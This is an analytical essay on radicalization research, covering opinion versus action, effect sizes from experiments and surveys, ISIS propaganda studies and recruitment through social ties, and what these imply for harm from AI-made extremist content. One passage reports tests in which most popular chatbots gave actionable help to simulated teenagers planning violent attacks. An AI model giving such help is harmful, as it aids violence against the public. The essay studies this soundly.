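# What radicalization research implies for estimates of harm from AI-generated extremist content

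## Radicalization, recruitment and the question of what AI adds

Radicalization usually means the process by which a person comes to support political violence or take part in it. Scholars once used the word for any move toward more radical politics. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it took on a practical meaning because security officials wanted to identify what comes before a terrorist attack in time to prevent one. A large body of research followed, most of it about jihadist groups and much of the rest about the far right. Governments now also face the question of whether AI systems that write fluent text on request will increase the number of terrorists.

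One argument is that because a model can write convincing propaganda, it will produce more terrorists. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) came close to this argument in a March letter to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The committee wrote that generative AI lets violent extremists produce large volumes of tailored propaganda cheaply, "significantly lowering barriers to radicalization." A few months earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that terrorist propaganda led to the New Year's Day attack in New Orleans, which killed 14 people. In the same statement, carried in The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025), he welcomed a bill on generative AI as a way to keep terrorist groups from using it to radicalize and recruit. Neither statement includes an estimate of how many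 people the new material would radicalize, and the committee concedes that the challenges of countering such uses "are not well understood."

### From a text to an attack

At least six things have to happen between the writing of a text and an attack that the text helped to cause.

| Step | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Someone uses a model to make extremist content | Quality, cost and volume of the output |
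| Distribution | The content gets to places where people could see it | Platform data on posts, shares and removals |
| Attention | People open it, follow it and take it seriously | Viewing records, surveys of exposure |
| Change of attitude | Some of them come to see violence as justified | Experiments with a comparison group |
| Intent | Some of those become willing to use violence themselves | Surveys of intentions, repeated over time |
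| Act | Some of those attack, or directly support an attack | Court records, comparisons of attackers with nonviolent radicals |

The case for concern is easiest to make about production. Recruitment messages tend to name a problem, propose a solution, and explain why action is necessary and who should take it, according to *Effectiveness of Educational Programmes to Prevent and Counter Online Violent Extremist Propaganda* (2025), the protocol for a systematic review. A model that can draft a fundraising appeal can also write a message with these elements.

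Even good evidence that AI can produce extremist content does not show that the content reaches or influences people. In *Research Perspectives on Online Radicalisation*, a review of a decade of studies, Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai (2017) stress that the availability of a message does not equal its reach, and that a message has far more force when it comes from a person or group the audience already regards as legitimate. Using a model to write a message does not give the sender that legitimacy.

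Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people come across a propaganda video, one in ten watches it through, one in a hundred of those comes to justify violence, and one in a hundred of those goes on to act. The video has then contributed to one attacker. A second video, made with AI, adds another attacker only if it reaches new viewers or has a stronger effect on the existing ones. If the same people watch it instead of the first and respond in the same way, the total stays at one. This is called displacement, meaning that AI-made material replaces human-made material that the same person would have seen.

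### Opinion and action

The inference is weakest in the last steps of the table because the word "radicalization" is ambiguous. Cognitive radicalization means coming to support, justify or intend political violence. A student who decides that bombing a ministry would be right has radicalized in this sense, even if he never acts on that belief. Behavioral radicalization means taking part in political violence or in acts that directly support it, as a courier for a bomb plot does. Official definitions differ in what they count as radicalization. The Danish security service's definition, quoted by Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai, refers to a growing acceptance of "undemocratic or violent means". The Dutch service's definition includes support for far-reaching social change that may endanger the democratic order, with or without violence.

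Early models treated radical opinion and violent action as parts of a single process. In the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam's 2005 staircase model, a person climbs one floor at a time, in a fixed order, from a sense of injustice through anger and moral justification to joining a group and finally to killing. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) object that the step from justifying terrorism to taking part in it most needs explaining, and that Moghaddam treats it like any other. They replace the staircase with two pyramids, one for opinion and one for action.

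The base of the opinion pyramid is people who do not care about a cause. Sympathizers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence for it, are above them, followed by justifiers, who do justify violence. The few people at the top feel a personal moral duty to take up violence. The base of the action pyramid is people who do nothing for the cause. Activists, who act legally, are above them, followed by radicals, who break the law, and terrorists, who attack civilians. Everyone has a place on both pyramids. People can skip levels as they move up or down, and a high place on one pyramid does not imply a high place on the other.

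McCauley and Moskalenko support the separation of radical ideas from radical action by comparing how many people hold such ideas with how many act. In polls, at least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and in Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which projects to roughly 50,000 adults in each country. They estimate that perhaps hundreds of people took jihadist action. Five hundred in 50,000 would be 1 percent, and their rule of thumb is that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act, though both counts are rough and so is the ratio.

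The size of the opinion pyramid also depends heavily on the survey question. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, surveyed 8,248 American adults in mid-2025. When they listed 20 specific objectives, such as stopping police violence or illegal immigration, 35.6 percent of respondents called violence usually or always justified for at least one. When they asked about important political objectives in general, the figure was 2.5 percent. Only 1.8 percent were very or completely willing to kill someone for such an objective. A companion paper, *Support for authoritarianism and use of force* (2026), reports that 2.7 percent, or about 7.1 million adults, were very or completely willing to use violence to oppose the government's enforcement of its policies. Far fewer Americans commit political violence, so most people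 who say they are willing do not act on it.

People also act without holding radical ideas. Some join a militant group out of love for a friend or relative already in it, others for status or to escape a personal problem, and some adopt the ideology only afterward. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motivation why so few people with radical opinions ever act. They give the case of Humam al-Balawi, who preached jihad online for months but did not act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan.

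Lone attackers fit the model least well because no group pulls them in. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that many are isolated, depressed people with a grievance, more like school shooters than members of a movement. They concede that the model doesn't explain a second type well, socially connected people whose unusual sympathy for victims drives them to violence. The concession matters for AI because officials worry about the person alone with a screen.

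Other researchers put more weight on belief. In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a review of 127 studies, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) accept that fewer than 1 percent of people with radical beliefs ever commit radical violence. But they argue that such beliefs probably underlie almost all the violence that does occur, and they point to strong correlations between attitudes and acts. Both sides therefore agree that few believers become violent, which matters more for estimating the harm from propaganda than their disagreement about how much belief explains attacks. Still, multiplying the number of new believers by 1 percent would not give a sound forecast, because that figure is an average over people who reached their views by many routes, often in the company of others who shared them. Someone persuaded by a text alone may be much less likely to act.

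Factors that predict approval of violence may not predict violence itself. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, after noting that studies of intentions rarely include people who have committed political violence. They surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries and, separately, 80 jihadist offenders in Spanish prisons. Perceived discrimination was associated with radical intentions in the general population, but the association was weaker and less certain among the prisoners. The prisoner survey cannot settle whether the same factors predict violence, because the sample was small and the questions were about present intentions rather than past crimes.

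### Content, ties and recruitment

Extremist content is text, images, audio or video that promotes or justifies political violence or hatred of a group. The Islamic State magazine *Dabiq* is an example. Several of the surveys in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) asked about material of this kind. Exposure is passive when a person comes across the content, as when a beheading video appears in a teenager's feed. It is active when the person seeks out, posts or discusses the content. Active exposure is harder to interpret, because someone who searches for a jihadist magazine probably had some interest in jihad beforehand.

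A social tie is a relationship, online or face to face, through which trust and influence pass, such as one with an older cousin or a forum friend of two years. Recruitment is entry into a violent group or plot, whether others bring the person in or the person seeks it out. A man who follows his brother into a cell is a recruit, even if he has never read any propaganda. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai divide theories of how people join into top-down accounts, in which a recruiter or preacher brings people in, and bottom-up accounts, in which friends draw one another in.

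Ellenberg and Kruglanski (2026) argue in *Socioideology* that ideology and social influence cannot be separated in the terrorism of the 2020s. They may well be right about how people experience the two, but a researcher who wants to know what effect an AI-written leaflet has must still find out how much of that apparent effect is due to the friend who passed it on.

### Three things an AI system might do

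An AI system could act as an author, writing extremist leaflets or generating videos. It could act as a conversation partner, answering a particular person's doubts over hours or weeks, which makes it more like a social tie than a pamphlet. It could also give operational help with planning or carrying out an attack. The first two roles influence what people believe, but operational help affects means and opportunity, so it could make an attack more likely without changing anyone's mind.

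Public debate often mixes up persuasion and operational help. The House Homeland Security Committee, for example, moves from propaganda to AI agents that plan and carry out tasks for terrorists within a few lines. Operational help has its own evidence, and it bears on radicalization only when someone counts it as persuasion.

SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports on tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Eight of ten popular chatbots gave actionable assistance to simulated teenagers who were planning violent attacks. This is a finding about output quality, meaning how fluent, credible, persuasive-looking or policy-breaking an answer is, judged from the answer alone. Because the teenagers were fictional, the tests could not show that the answers changed anyone.

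Uplift is the change in an outcome caused by access to an AI system, compared with the outcome if the person had used other available tools. Suppose a propagandist needs an afternoon to write a leaflet with a word processor and ten minutes with a model, but readers find the two leaflets equally convincing. The model then provides a large uplift in speed and none in persuasion. In its first question, the committee asked the auditors how AI has changed extremists' ability to conduct terrorist activities, which is a question about uplift.

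Marginal harm is the harm that occurs with AI minus the harm that would have occurred without it. If a country has ten attacks in a year and would have had nine without AI, the marginal harm is one attack, even if all ten attackers used a chatbot. Calculating this requires a base rate, which is how common an outcome is in a population before any added influence. The base rate for terrorist acts is very low.

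### How to read the numbers

Studies of radicalization report most of their results in two statistics. One is the correlation coefficient, r, which describes how closely two measures move together across people. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. In their 2021 review, Wolfowicz and colleagues call values from 0.30 to 0.49 moderate and 0.50 or more large, and they report a correlation of 0.48 between radical attitudes and radical intentions. Squaring 0.48 gives 0.23, so differences in attitude statistically account for about 23 percent of the variation in intentions.

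A correlation between exposure to extremist content and radicalization does not show which came first, or whether something else caused both. People with low self-control, for example, seem to encounter more extremist content and are also more prone to radicalization, which would create a correlation even if the content had no effect.

The standardized mean difference, g, suits experiments. Researchers show extremist content to one group and something neutral to another, measure support for violence in both, and divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. A correction then shrinks the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it:

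g = J × (mean of exposed group − mean of comparison group) / standard deviation, where J = 1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1)

Here df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of participants minus two. If two groups, each with 20 people, average 2.4 and 2.2 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, the raw difference is 0.20, J is 0.98, and g is 0.196. With 400 participants, the correction is negligible.

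In their 2022 review, Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled the few experiments on media exposure and cognitive radicalization and found an effect size (g) of 0.08. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average exposed person at about the 53rd percentile of the unexposed group. Even a shift this small can matter at the extremes. If 10 in 1,000 unexposed people hold opinions beyond some high threshold, shifting the whole curve by 0.08 standard deviations raises that number to about 12. This calculation assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount, and it concerns opinions, not attacks.

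Each such figure comes with a confidence interval, a range that accounts for sampling error, the chance differences between one sample and another. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval around the 0.08 runs from −0.03 to 0.19. It includes zero, so the experiments are equally compatible with no effect and with an effect twice the size of the estimate. Narrower intervals allow firmer conclusions. Wintemute and colleagues found that the share of Americans who would justify violence for at least one objective rose from 32.3 percent in 2024 (interval 31.0 to 33.6) to 35.6 percent in 2025 (34.1 to 37.0). The two intervals do not overlap, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Confidence intervals do not account for other errors, such as those that arise when respondents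 lie or when a scale measures anger instead of support for violence.

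## Exposure to extremist material and its measured effects

Researchers have studied the effects of extremist material in two main ways. A few have shown it to volunteers and measured their views afterward. Many more have surveyed people about what they have seen and what they think of violence. Wolfowicz and colleagues combined both kinds of study in their 2022 review, the source of the 0.08 effect size. They searched for work published up to August 2020 and included 4 experiments and 49 observational studies.

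| Type of study | Exposure | Outcome | Pooled estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | One-time | Attitudes and intentions | g = 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| Experiment | One-time, people high in trait aggression | Attitudes and intentions | g = 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Observational | Passive, online | Attitudes and intentions | r = 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Observational | Active, online | Attitudes and intentions | r = 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
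| Observational | Passive, online | Violent behavior | r = 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Observational | Active, online | Violent behavior | r = 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.36 |

Trait aggression is a lasting tendency to react with anger or hostility. The table's two statistics use different scales, which hides how far apart the results are. In an experiment that shows the material to half of the participants, a g of 0.08 corresponds to an r of about 0.04. The survey correlation between passive exposure and attitudes is six times as large.

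### What the experiments showed people

Only one of the four experiments behind the 0.08 figure used terrorist propaganda. Shortland and colleagues showed American participants a video of about six minutes made by the Islamic State (ISIS). Kalmoe gave people violent or neutral political messages. Azeem and colleagues used positive and negative news stories about political events, with one sample in the United States and one in Pakistan. Jones and Paris showed some participants clips from action films and others footage of a political protest. Together, the four experiments had 12 samples and 3,196 participants.

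Participants then answered questions about whether various radical acts were justified. Only Shortland's team used a scale that earlier research had validated as a measure of radicalization rather than something similar. None of the teams reported measuring participants' views beforehand. The groups can still be compared because random assignment makes them similar on average, but without the earlier measurements, nobody can tell whether a small average shift came from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way.

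The pooled figure also combines two sets of results that point in opposite directions. For eight samples, the reviewers calculated the effect from group averages and got 0.19 (interval 0.09 to 0.29). For the other four, they had only regression results, which gave an effect of −0.10 (−0.20 to 0.00), meaning that exposure slightly lowered support for violence. Wolfowicz and colleagues conclude that the regression results lower the overall estimate and that 0.19 may be closer to the truth.

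The split could also reflect differences in the material tested. Only Kalmoe and Shortland's team analyzed their data by regression, and together they ran four samples. If those are the four samples in the group with the negative result, the only test of real terrorist propaganda is among them, and the positive effect of 0.19 comes entirely from news stories, film clips and protest footage. In that case, 0.19 is a poor guide to the effect of an ISIS video. The negative figure is shaky too, since the reviewers warn that Shortland's models contained several overlapping comparisons, which can distort the estimates.

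The result for aggressive people also comes from Kalmoe's and Shortland's samples. A video that puts off most viewers but appeals to a hostile few would produce both the slightly negative average effect and the more positive effect among people high in aggression. *Online Radicalisation* (Mutton, Lewis and Marsden, 2023), a review for a British research center on security threats, cites a study in which aggression seemed to influence extremist views more than exposure to propaganda did.

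### Why surveys give larger numbers

General media use barely correlates with support for violence. In the 2022 review, r is 0.01 for television, 0.02 for Facebook and 0.05 for time spent online. The correlation is higher for more partisan material, at 0.10 for passive exposure to online content that is merely violent and 0.28 for content that promotes an extremist cause. The ideology in the content could explain this increase, but so could self-selection, because the more partisan the material, the larger the share of its audience that already agreed with it.

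Self-selection can produce a correlation between watching extremist videos and justifying political violence even if no video has changed anyone's mind. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 justify political violence, and that 40 of them have watched extremist videos, as have 108 of the other 900. The correlation is then 0.24, the same as the pooled figure for passive exposure.

A survey that measures viewing and opinions at the same time cannot show whether the viewing changed the opinions, and 45 of the 49 observational studies have that limitation. Recall adds to the problem because people who care about a subject are more likely to remember seeing something about it. The correlations can also shrink a great deal when researchers adjust for other influences, such as age and sex. The raw correlation between general media use and radical attitudes was 0.11, but it was zero in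 the studies that reported only adjusted figures.

Following the same people over time is a better test. The 2022 review found only two studies that did so. In one, Gvirsman and colleagues surveyed people in Israel and took account of their earlier beliefs and their exposure to violence in the media. They found no relationship between exposure and later radical attitudes.

A newer panel study had a similar result. Weiss, Koban and Matthes (2024), in *A narrow gateway from misogyny to the far right*, surveyed 1,522 people in Austria and reached 1,033 of them in a second wave. Exposure to far-right content on social media predicted none of their measures of radicalization. Exposure to sexist content did predict more contact with far-right content later, and it was related to far-right behavior but not to far-right attitudes. This last finding is odd if content changes people's attitudes before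 their behavior. Sexist content may lead people into groups where they pick up the behavior, or the finding may be due to chance, since the study had many outcomes. About a third of the sample dropped out between the waves, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

Viewing data do not depend on people's memory of what they watched. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) covers a year of viewing by YouTube users, some of whom became more ideologically extreme. The videos these users watched contained 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more grievance language than those watched by a comparison group. The gap existed at the start, and their exposure to both kinds of language fell over the year. This fits an existing preference for angry content better than it fits growing exposure making them more extreme, though high exposure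 at the start could have had a delayed effect.

Experiments with YouTube's recommendations suggest the same thing. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports these experiments and cites a study of browsing data in which people who watched extreme channels tended to be subscribers to them. Neither study is about support for violence.

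These newer studies make it less likely that passive exposure has a large effect on attitudes, but the evidence is limited because there are still so few of them. *Radicalization and the internet* (2026), a survey of 25 years of research, counts 34 longitudinal studies among 382 publications.

The figures for violent behavior have other weaknesses, though they may be less open to the objection because an attack comes after whatever the attacker watched. In two of the four samples behind the figure for passive exposure, researchers measured general social media use rather than exposure to extremist content. In the other two, the correlation was 0.17. Most of the behavior is also self-reported, and much of it falls well short of terrorism. The correlation was 0.32 where people reported their own violence and 0.13 where researchers compared terrorists with other people, but with so few studies,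 that difference could be due to chance.

Wolfowicz and colleagues take these numbers seriously, noting that exposure to extremist content predicts radical behavior about as well as low self-control does (0.28) and nearly as well as having deviant peers. Most risk factors correlate less strongly with behavior than with attitudes. For extremist content the two correlations are about equal, so they suggest that it may help turn existing beliefs into action. For example, a man who already thinks an attack would be justified might become more likely to carry one out after finding people and videos that confirm his view.

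The harm from additional AI-made extremist material may depend largely on whether it gives committed seekers anything they did not already have. These seekers, whose exposure worries officials most, have had magazines, videos and forums for years, so AI-made material should replace other extremist material more often for them than for anyone else.

### What a single viewing can miss

The experiments are biased in the other direction, toward underestimating the effect. Real followers of a movement may choose to watch its videos for months and talk about them with others. For good ethical reasons, researchers do not put volunteers through anything like that, so a study of one six-minute video cannot measure the effect of months of exposure.

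Nobody knows how to estimate the effect of repeated exposure from the effect of a single viewing. If one viewing shifts a person by 0.08 standard deviations and the effect fades by the next day, someone who watches one video a day for 50 days ends up no more than 0.08 above where he began. If the effects all lasted and added up, he would move by four standard deviations, which is far too large to be plausible for an average person. The true effect must lie between these two figures, but the experiments can't show where because none of them repeated the exposure.

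Repeated exposure to extremist content may matter because people can get used to it. *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information* (Schumann, Clemmow and colleagues, 2024) cites research on hate speech in which people repeatedly exposed to verbal abuse became less upset by it. Those who were less upset were also more prejudiced against its targets. Extremist content could work the same way, putting people off at first and influencing them only after it no longer shocks them.

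Averages can also hide rare but large effects. If a video moved one viewer in a hundred by two standard deviations and left the other 99 unchanged, the average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations, far too small for the pooled experiments to detect. In a large audience, though, that one percent would be many people. Volunteers for psychology experiments may include hardly anyone this susceptible.

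Selection and persuasion can also reinforce each other. In communication researcher Michael Slater's reinforcing spirals model, people choose material that fits their views, hold those views more firmly as a result, and then choose more of it. A panel study that controls for earlier attitudes removes the part of this effect that built up before the first survey, so its result applies to the months between surveys rather than a person's whole history of viewing.

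Interviews with radicalized people do not settle how much extremist material influenced them. Some have said that their hostility and willingness to use violence grew out of the propaganda they consumed. But when Baugut and Neumann interviewed dozens of imprisoned terrorism offenders, the prisoners thought, as most people do on any subject, that the media had little influence on their own beliefs and a good deal on other people's.

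### Islamic State propaganda on Twitter

Researchers can get around the limits of the laboratory by observing how people react to propaganda in their ordinary surroundings. *Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns* (Mitts, Phillips and Walter, 2022) did this with Islamic State material that circulated on Twitter in 2015 and 2016. The study covered about 26,000 messages and more than 200,000 followers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How ISIS Really Recruits its Members*. Phillips's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Extremist Media Strategies and Radicalization* (2022), includes a longer version of the study.

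The team used software to transcribe the speech in the group's videos and identify the objects on screen, and sorted the messages by theme. They then searched Twitter for posts that shared each release. They counted a user as exposed to a release if he followed an account that had shared it, and compared exposed users with other ISIS followers who did not follow such an account. They used machine learning models to identify which of millions of posts expressed support for the group.

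The team used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how much each group changed from the day before a release appeared to the day after. Suppose that exposed followers go from 20 pro-ISIS posts per thousand to 26, while the others go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect is 4 per thousand, the exposed group's rise of 6 minus the other group's rise of 2. Because the method compares changes, one group can be more radical to begin with without biasing the estimate. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the propaganda.

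Support for ISIS rose after messages about comradeship among fighters, grievances, ideology, and the material rewards of joining, such as free housing. Videos of brutal violence lowered support, and followers who had seen them were still posting less in favor of ISIS months later. Appeals to comradeship or reward no longer raised support when the same video contained violent scenes. However, a small minority who had expressed strong support beforehand became more supportive after watching the violence.

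This is much better evidence of persuasion than a one-off survey can provide, but everyone in the study had already chosen to follow ISIS accounts. Phillips says the research covers the stage after someone has begun to follow an extremist group and before any violence. The study cannot show how one of the videos would affect a teenager who came across it by accident.

The study also measured posts rather than recruitment, private beliefs or journeys to Syria, and the researchers could not see whether followers had watched the videos that appeared in their feeds. They report, among other changes, more talk about foreign fighters and the group's actions in Syria and Iraq, which could reflect interest as much as approval. A fall in supportive posts after a beheading video could mean disgust, or that people had become careful about what they said in public. Mitts says in Columbia Magazine that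 the nonviolent content "is feeding ISIS's pipeline of new recruits," which may be true but goes beyond what the study measured.

Evidence from a very different population supports the contrast between violent and nonviolent messages. In *Terrorist Propaganda*, Child, Gehring and colleagues (2024) used quarterly surveys that NATO commissioned in Afghanistan. For each respondent, they counted the Islamic State videos released worldwide since the previous round of interviews, excluding those filmed in Afghanistan because local events could have influenced both the filming and people's opinions. Support for the group fell after it released a larger number of violent videos and rose after it released more videos of its governing, such as handing out food or teaching religion.

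The number of videos in circulation is a crude measure of exposure, since many respondents will have seen none of them, and other events in the same months could have affected opinion. Still, the difference is more credible because it appears in both studies, which used quite different measures and examined groups with little in common: ordinary Afghans living through a war and ISIS followers on Twitter.

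The volume of AI-generated propaganda is therefore a weak guide to its effect. A model that produced thousands more gruesome videos might reduce support for a group among most of its audience, while a smaller amount of pleasant material about belonging and reward could win more support. Mitts notes that companies' software for finding terrorist content is better at spotting knives, blood and flames, so the more persuasive videos stay online longer.

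### Chance encounters and deliberate search

Far more people come across extremist content by accident than go looking for it. In a Belgian survey of teenagers and young adults cited by Schumann and colleagues, about half had come across such material online by accident, while 96.2 percent had never actively looked for it. In *Exposure to extremist online content could lead to violent radicalization*, Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 5,182 studies and found 11 that met their standards, which were too different to combine into a single figure. These studies offered tentative evidence that exposure is associated with extremist attitudes and political violence, and that people who actively seek violent material are more likely to take part in violence than those who see it passively. Hassan and colleagues describe the internet's role as "decision-shaping" and say that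 offline factors also play a part in the decision itself.

In their Belgian survey, Pauwels and Schils found that more frequent accidental exposure was associated with twice the likelihood of having committed political violence. More frequent searching was associated with four times the likelihood of violence against people and six times the likelihood of violence against property. These ratios took other risk factors into account, but they have the same weakness as the correlations, because people who have already committed political violence may look for material that justifies it.

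Schumann and colleagues surveyed 1,495 people in the United Kingdom about 14 kinds of active exposure to extremist material and 9 kinds of accidental exposure. They then used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and found six groups. The largest group had almost no exposure of either kind. Two groups had come across extremist material by accident but were unlikely to have sought it, and the other three had both sought it and come across it by accident. No group had sought the material without also coming across it by accident.

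Participants rated their willingness to support or join in action that might turn violent on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 1.76 in the group with almost no exposure, 2.13 and 2.38 in the two groups with mainly accidental exposure, and about 2.85 in two of the groups that also searched. In the smallest group, whose members were very likely to have had both kinds of exposure, it was 4.20, just above the midpoint of the scale. Active exposure mattered more than a higher chance of accidental exposure, which made no reliable difference between the two mainly accidental groups.

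The researchers say these findings do not show that searching for extremist material causes support for violence. They treat searching as a sign that a person may already be committed, which makes it useful for assessing risk even if the material has no effect. Accidental exposure is better evidence of the effect of content, because people do not choose it for its message. But friends and hobbies still influence what people come across, so the groups may differ in other ways. The two accidental groups were somewhat more supportive of violence than the group with no exposure, and a small persuasive effect or a slightly different circle of friends could explain that equally well.

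The survey's measure of active exposure includes conversations as well as content. The most common item, reported by 28 percent of participants, was having talked in person with people who support political violence, while 14 percent had searched for websites, memes or videos that support it. The group with the highest scores may therefore owe some of its radicalism to conversations rather than to anything its members read or watched. Similarly, American University's *Face-to-Face Propaganda Is Most Effective to Influence Public Sympathy to ISIS* (2021) reports a survey in which propaganda delivered in person had a stronger link with sympathy for ISIS than propaganda in traditional or online media.

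## Recruitment through friends, family and groups

Propaganda seems to work best in person. Researchers who study recruitment think this is because people usually enter a violent movement through someone they already know and become committed in that person's company, while extremist material plays a supporting role.

Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, gave the best-known version of this account in *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004). He wanted to explain who had joined the global Salafi jihad, the movement that includes al-Qaeda and was behind the September 11 attacks. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book, he studied 172 participants. Sixty-eight percent had friends in the jihad, and another 20 percent had close relatives who already belonged. Seventy percent joined while living outside their country of origin. Many had gone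 abroad to study, grown lonely and looked for company around a mosque, sometimes with little earlier interest in religion.

Sageman's data were weak. According to Pinkley's 2005 review of *Understanding Terror Networks* in a CIA journal, Sageman acknowledged that he relied on court records and press reports, that the people he knew most about were not typical of the rest, and that he had no control group. Without one, nobody can tell how unusual the 88 percent is, because lonely students who never became terrorists may also have had friends in the movement.

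Pinkley also disagrees with Sageman about who starts the process. Sageman thought that groups of friends decided to join and then looked for a way in, and he had found no accounts of al-Qaeda recruiters lurking in mosques. But he also described "brokers" in cities such as London and Hamburg who connected such groups with the organization. Pinkley argues that these brokers were recruiters, though on either view the groups needed a personal contact to join.

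By 2008 Sageman had examined nearly 500 cases, and more than two-thirds were still people who had joined with friends or were related to members, according to Government Executive's *Analyst warns of third Islamic terrorist wave, enabled by Internet* (2008). Yet the same year he wrote that "face-to-face radicalization has been replaced by online radicalization." The newspaper article *The Homegrown Young Radicals Of Next-Gen Jihad* gives a milder version, that the replacement had only started. *Jihad Dramatically Transformed?*, a critique of Sageman's claim, finds that it rests on only one article and six terrorism cases.

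Even Sageman's revised thesis gives little support to fears about propaganda. He played down the images on jihadist websites and stressed forums and chat rooms, where he thought young people now found the support they had once found among friends. He still thought that social ties drew people in, but that these ties now formed online.

### Tracing the ties of foreign fighters

Data on foreign fighters, people who travel to join a war abroad, can be used to test the two positions. *German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq* (Reynolds, 2016) used press reports to profile 99 people who left Germany between 2012 and 2015. Fighters mobilized by friends and recruiters should have known one another beforehand, come from the same towns and traveled together, while those mobilized by the internet should have been scattered and unconnected.

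Reynolds built the network in layers. Seventy-one of the 99 fighters had a personal connection to at least one other fighter before leaving. When he added recruiters, supporters and well-known preachers, 82 had a tie to someone in the network. He then linked people who had taken part in the same organizations, such as Millatu Ibrahim, a Salafist group that the German government banned in 2012. (Salafism is a movement to restore what its followers see as the original form of Islam.) With those links added, 79 of the 99 belonged to a single connected network. Nearly 60 percent of the fighters came from nine cities, and at least 34 people traveled in groups.

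He then examined the 20 people outside the network one by one. Press reports confirmed online recruitment for four of them, and it seemed likely for three more. Another four had probably met their recruiters in person, and he could not classify the other nine. He therefore estimated that 4 to 16 percent of the whole group had been recruited online. The journal version, *Social Network Analysis of German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq* (Reynolds and Hafez, 2017), reports "meager support" for the theory that social media radicalized the fighters.

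Reynolds's method favors people with social ties, because he found many of his names in articles about fighters he had already identified. This bias probably matters little, because a German government study of 378 fighters, which drew on official records, also found that 79 percent had links to the Salafist scene. A more serious problem is that he looked for online influence only among the 20 unconnected people. A man who had two friends in Millatu Ibrahim and watched Islamic State videos every night would count as a case of social mobilization, so the 16 percent is not an upper limit on the internet's influence.

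Kanol's *Contexts of Radicalization of Jihadi Foreign Fighters from Europe* (2022) partly avoids this problem by recording first contact with radical ideas separately from later influences, and allowing several later influences per person. The study covers 1,019 jihadi foreign fighters from France, Germany and the United Kingdom who left, or tried to leave, between 2000 and 2016. Among the 442 whose first contact is known, 44 percent encountered radical ideas through family, friends or other acquaintances, and about a quarter through a mosque or religious association. The internet's share of first contacts rose from 5 percent among those who left by 2010 to 20 percent among those who left later. In the later group, personal ties contributed to further radicalization in 65 percent of cases and the internet in 35 percent.

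In Kanol's German sample, 75 percent belonged to one connected network when shared organizations were counted as links, which is close to Reynolds's result. In each country, between 9 and 15 percent of fighters had no known tie to another radical or a radical group. The internet became more important, as Sageman predicted, but did not replace personal contact.

These figures may still overstate the role of ties. First contact is unknown for 57 percent of the sample, and Kanol sometimes inferred it from a biography. If a man's father was a prominent Islamist, for example, Kanol assumed the father had introduced him to the ideas. Kanol also acknowledges that public sources may underreport what people did online.

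Results also vary by country. *Choosing Where to Fight*, by Jensen, Ferguson and colleagues, cites research in which 81 percent of Australian Islamic State fighters had a connection to at least one other foreign fighter, compared with 46 percent of Canadian ones.

### Peers and media compared

If social ties matter more than content, we might expect having radical friends to correlate more strongly with radicalization than exposure to extremist media does. The 2021 review by Wolfowicz and colleagues allows a rough comparison. It has no estimate of the relationship between media exposure and violent behavior, so the last figure in the table comes from their 2022 review.

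| Factor | r with radical attitudes (95 percent interval) | r with radical behavior (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Peers who support or take part in deviance, including radicalism | 0.17 (0.09 to 0.25) | 0.30 (0.13 to 0.46) |
| Radical family members | No estimate | 0.18 (0.02 to 0.32) |
| Contact with extremists on social media | No estimate | 0.31 (0.26 to 0.35) |
| Passive exposure to extremist media | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.33) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) |

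The media figure is higher than the figure for deviant peers for attitudes and lower for behavior, but the intervals for behavior overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The review also reports a correlation of 0.31 between attitudes and having friends of a similar background, but that measures how mixed a person's circle is, not whether the friends are radical.

The numbers therefore do not show that friends matter more than media overall. But the correlation for deviant peers is much higher for behavior than for attitudes, while the correlation for media is nearly the same for both. Friends may do more to turn a belief into an act than to create the belief. This evidence is weak, because the behavior figure for peers is based on four results that differ widely, and "deviant" covers ordinary delinquency as well as extremism.

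Background factors such as income, education and age explain less than either. In the 2021 review, all three have correlations with radical attitudes smaller than 0.10 in size. An earlier meta-analysis of 57 publications, *A Field-Wide Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Putative Risk and Protective Factors* (2020), also found the smallest effects for background factors.

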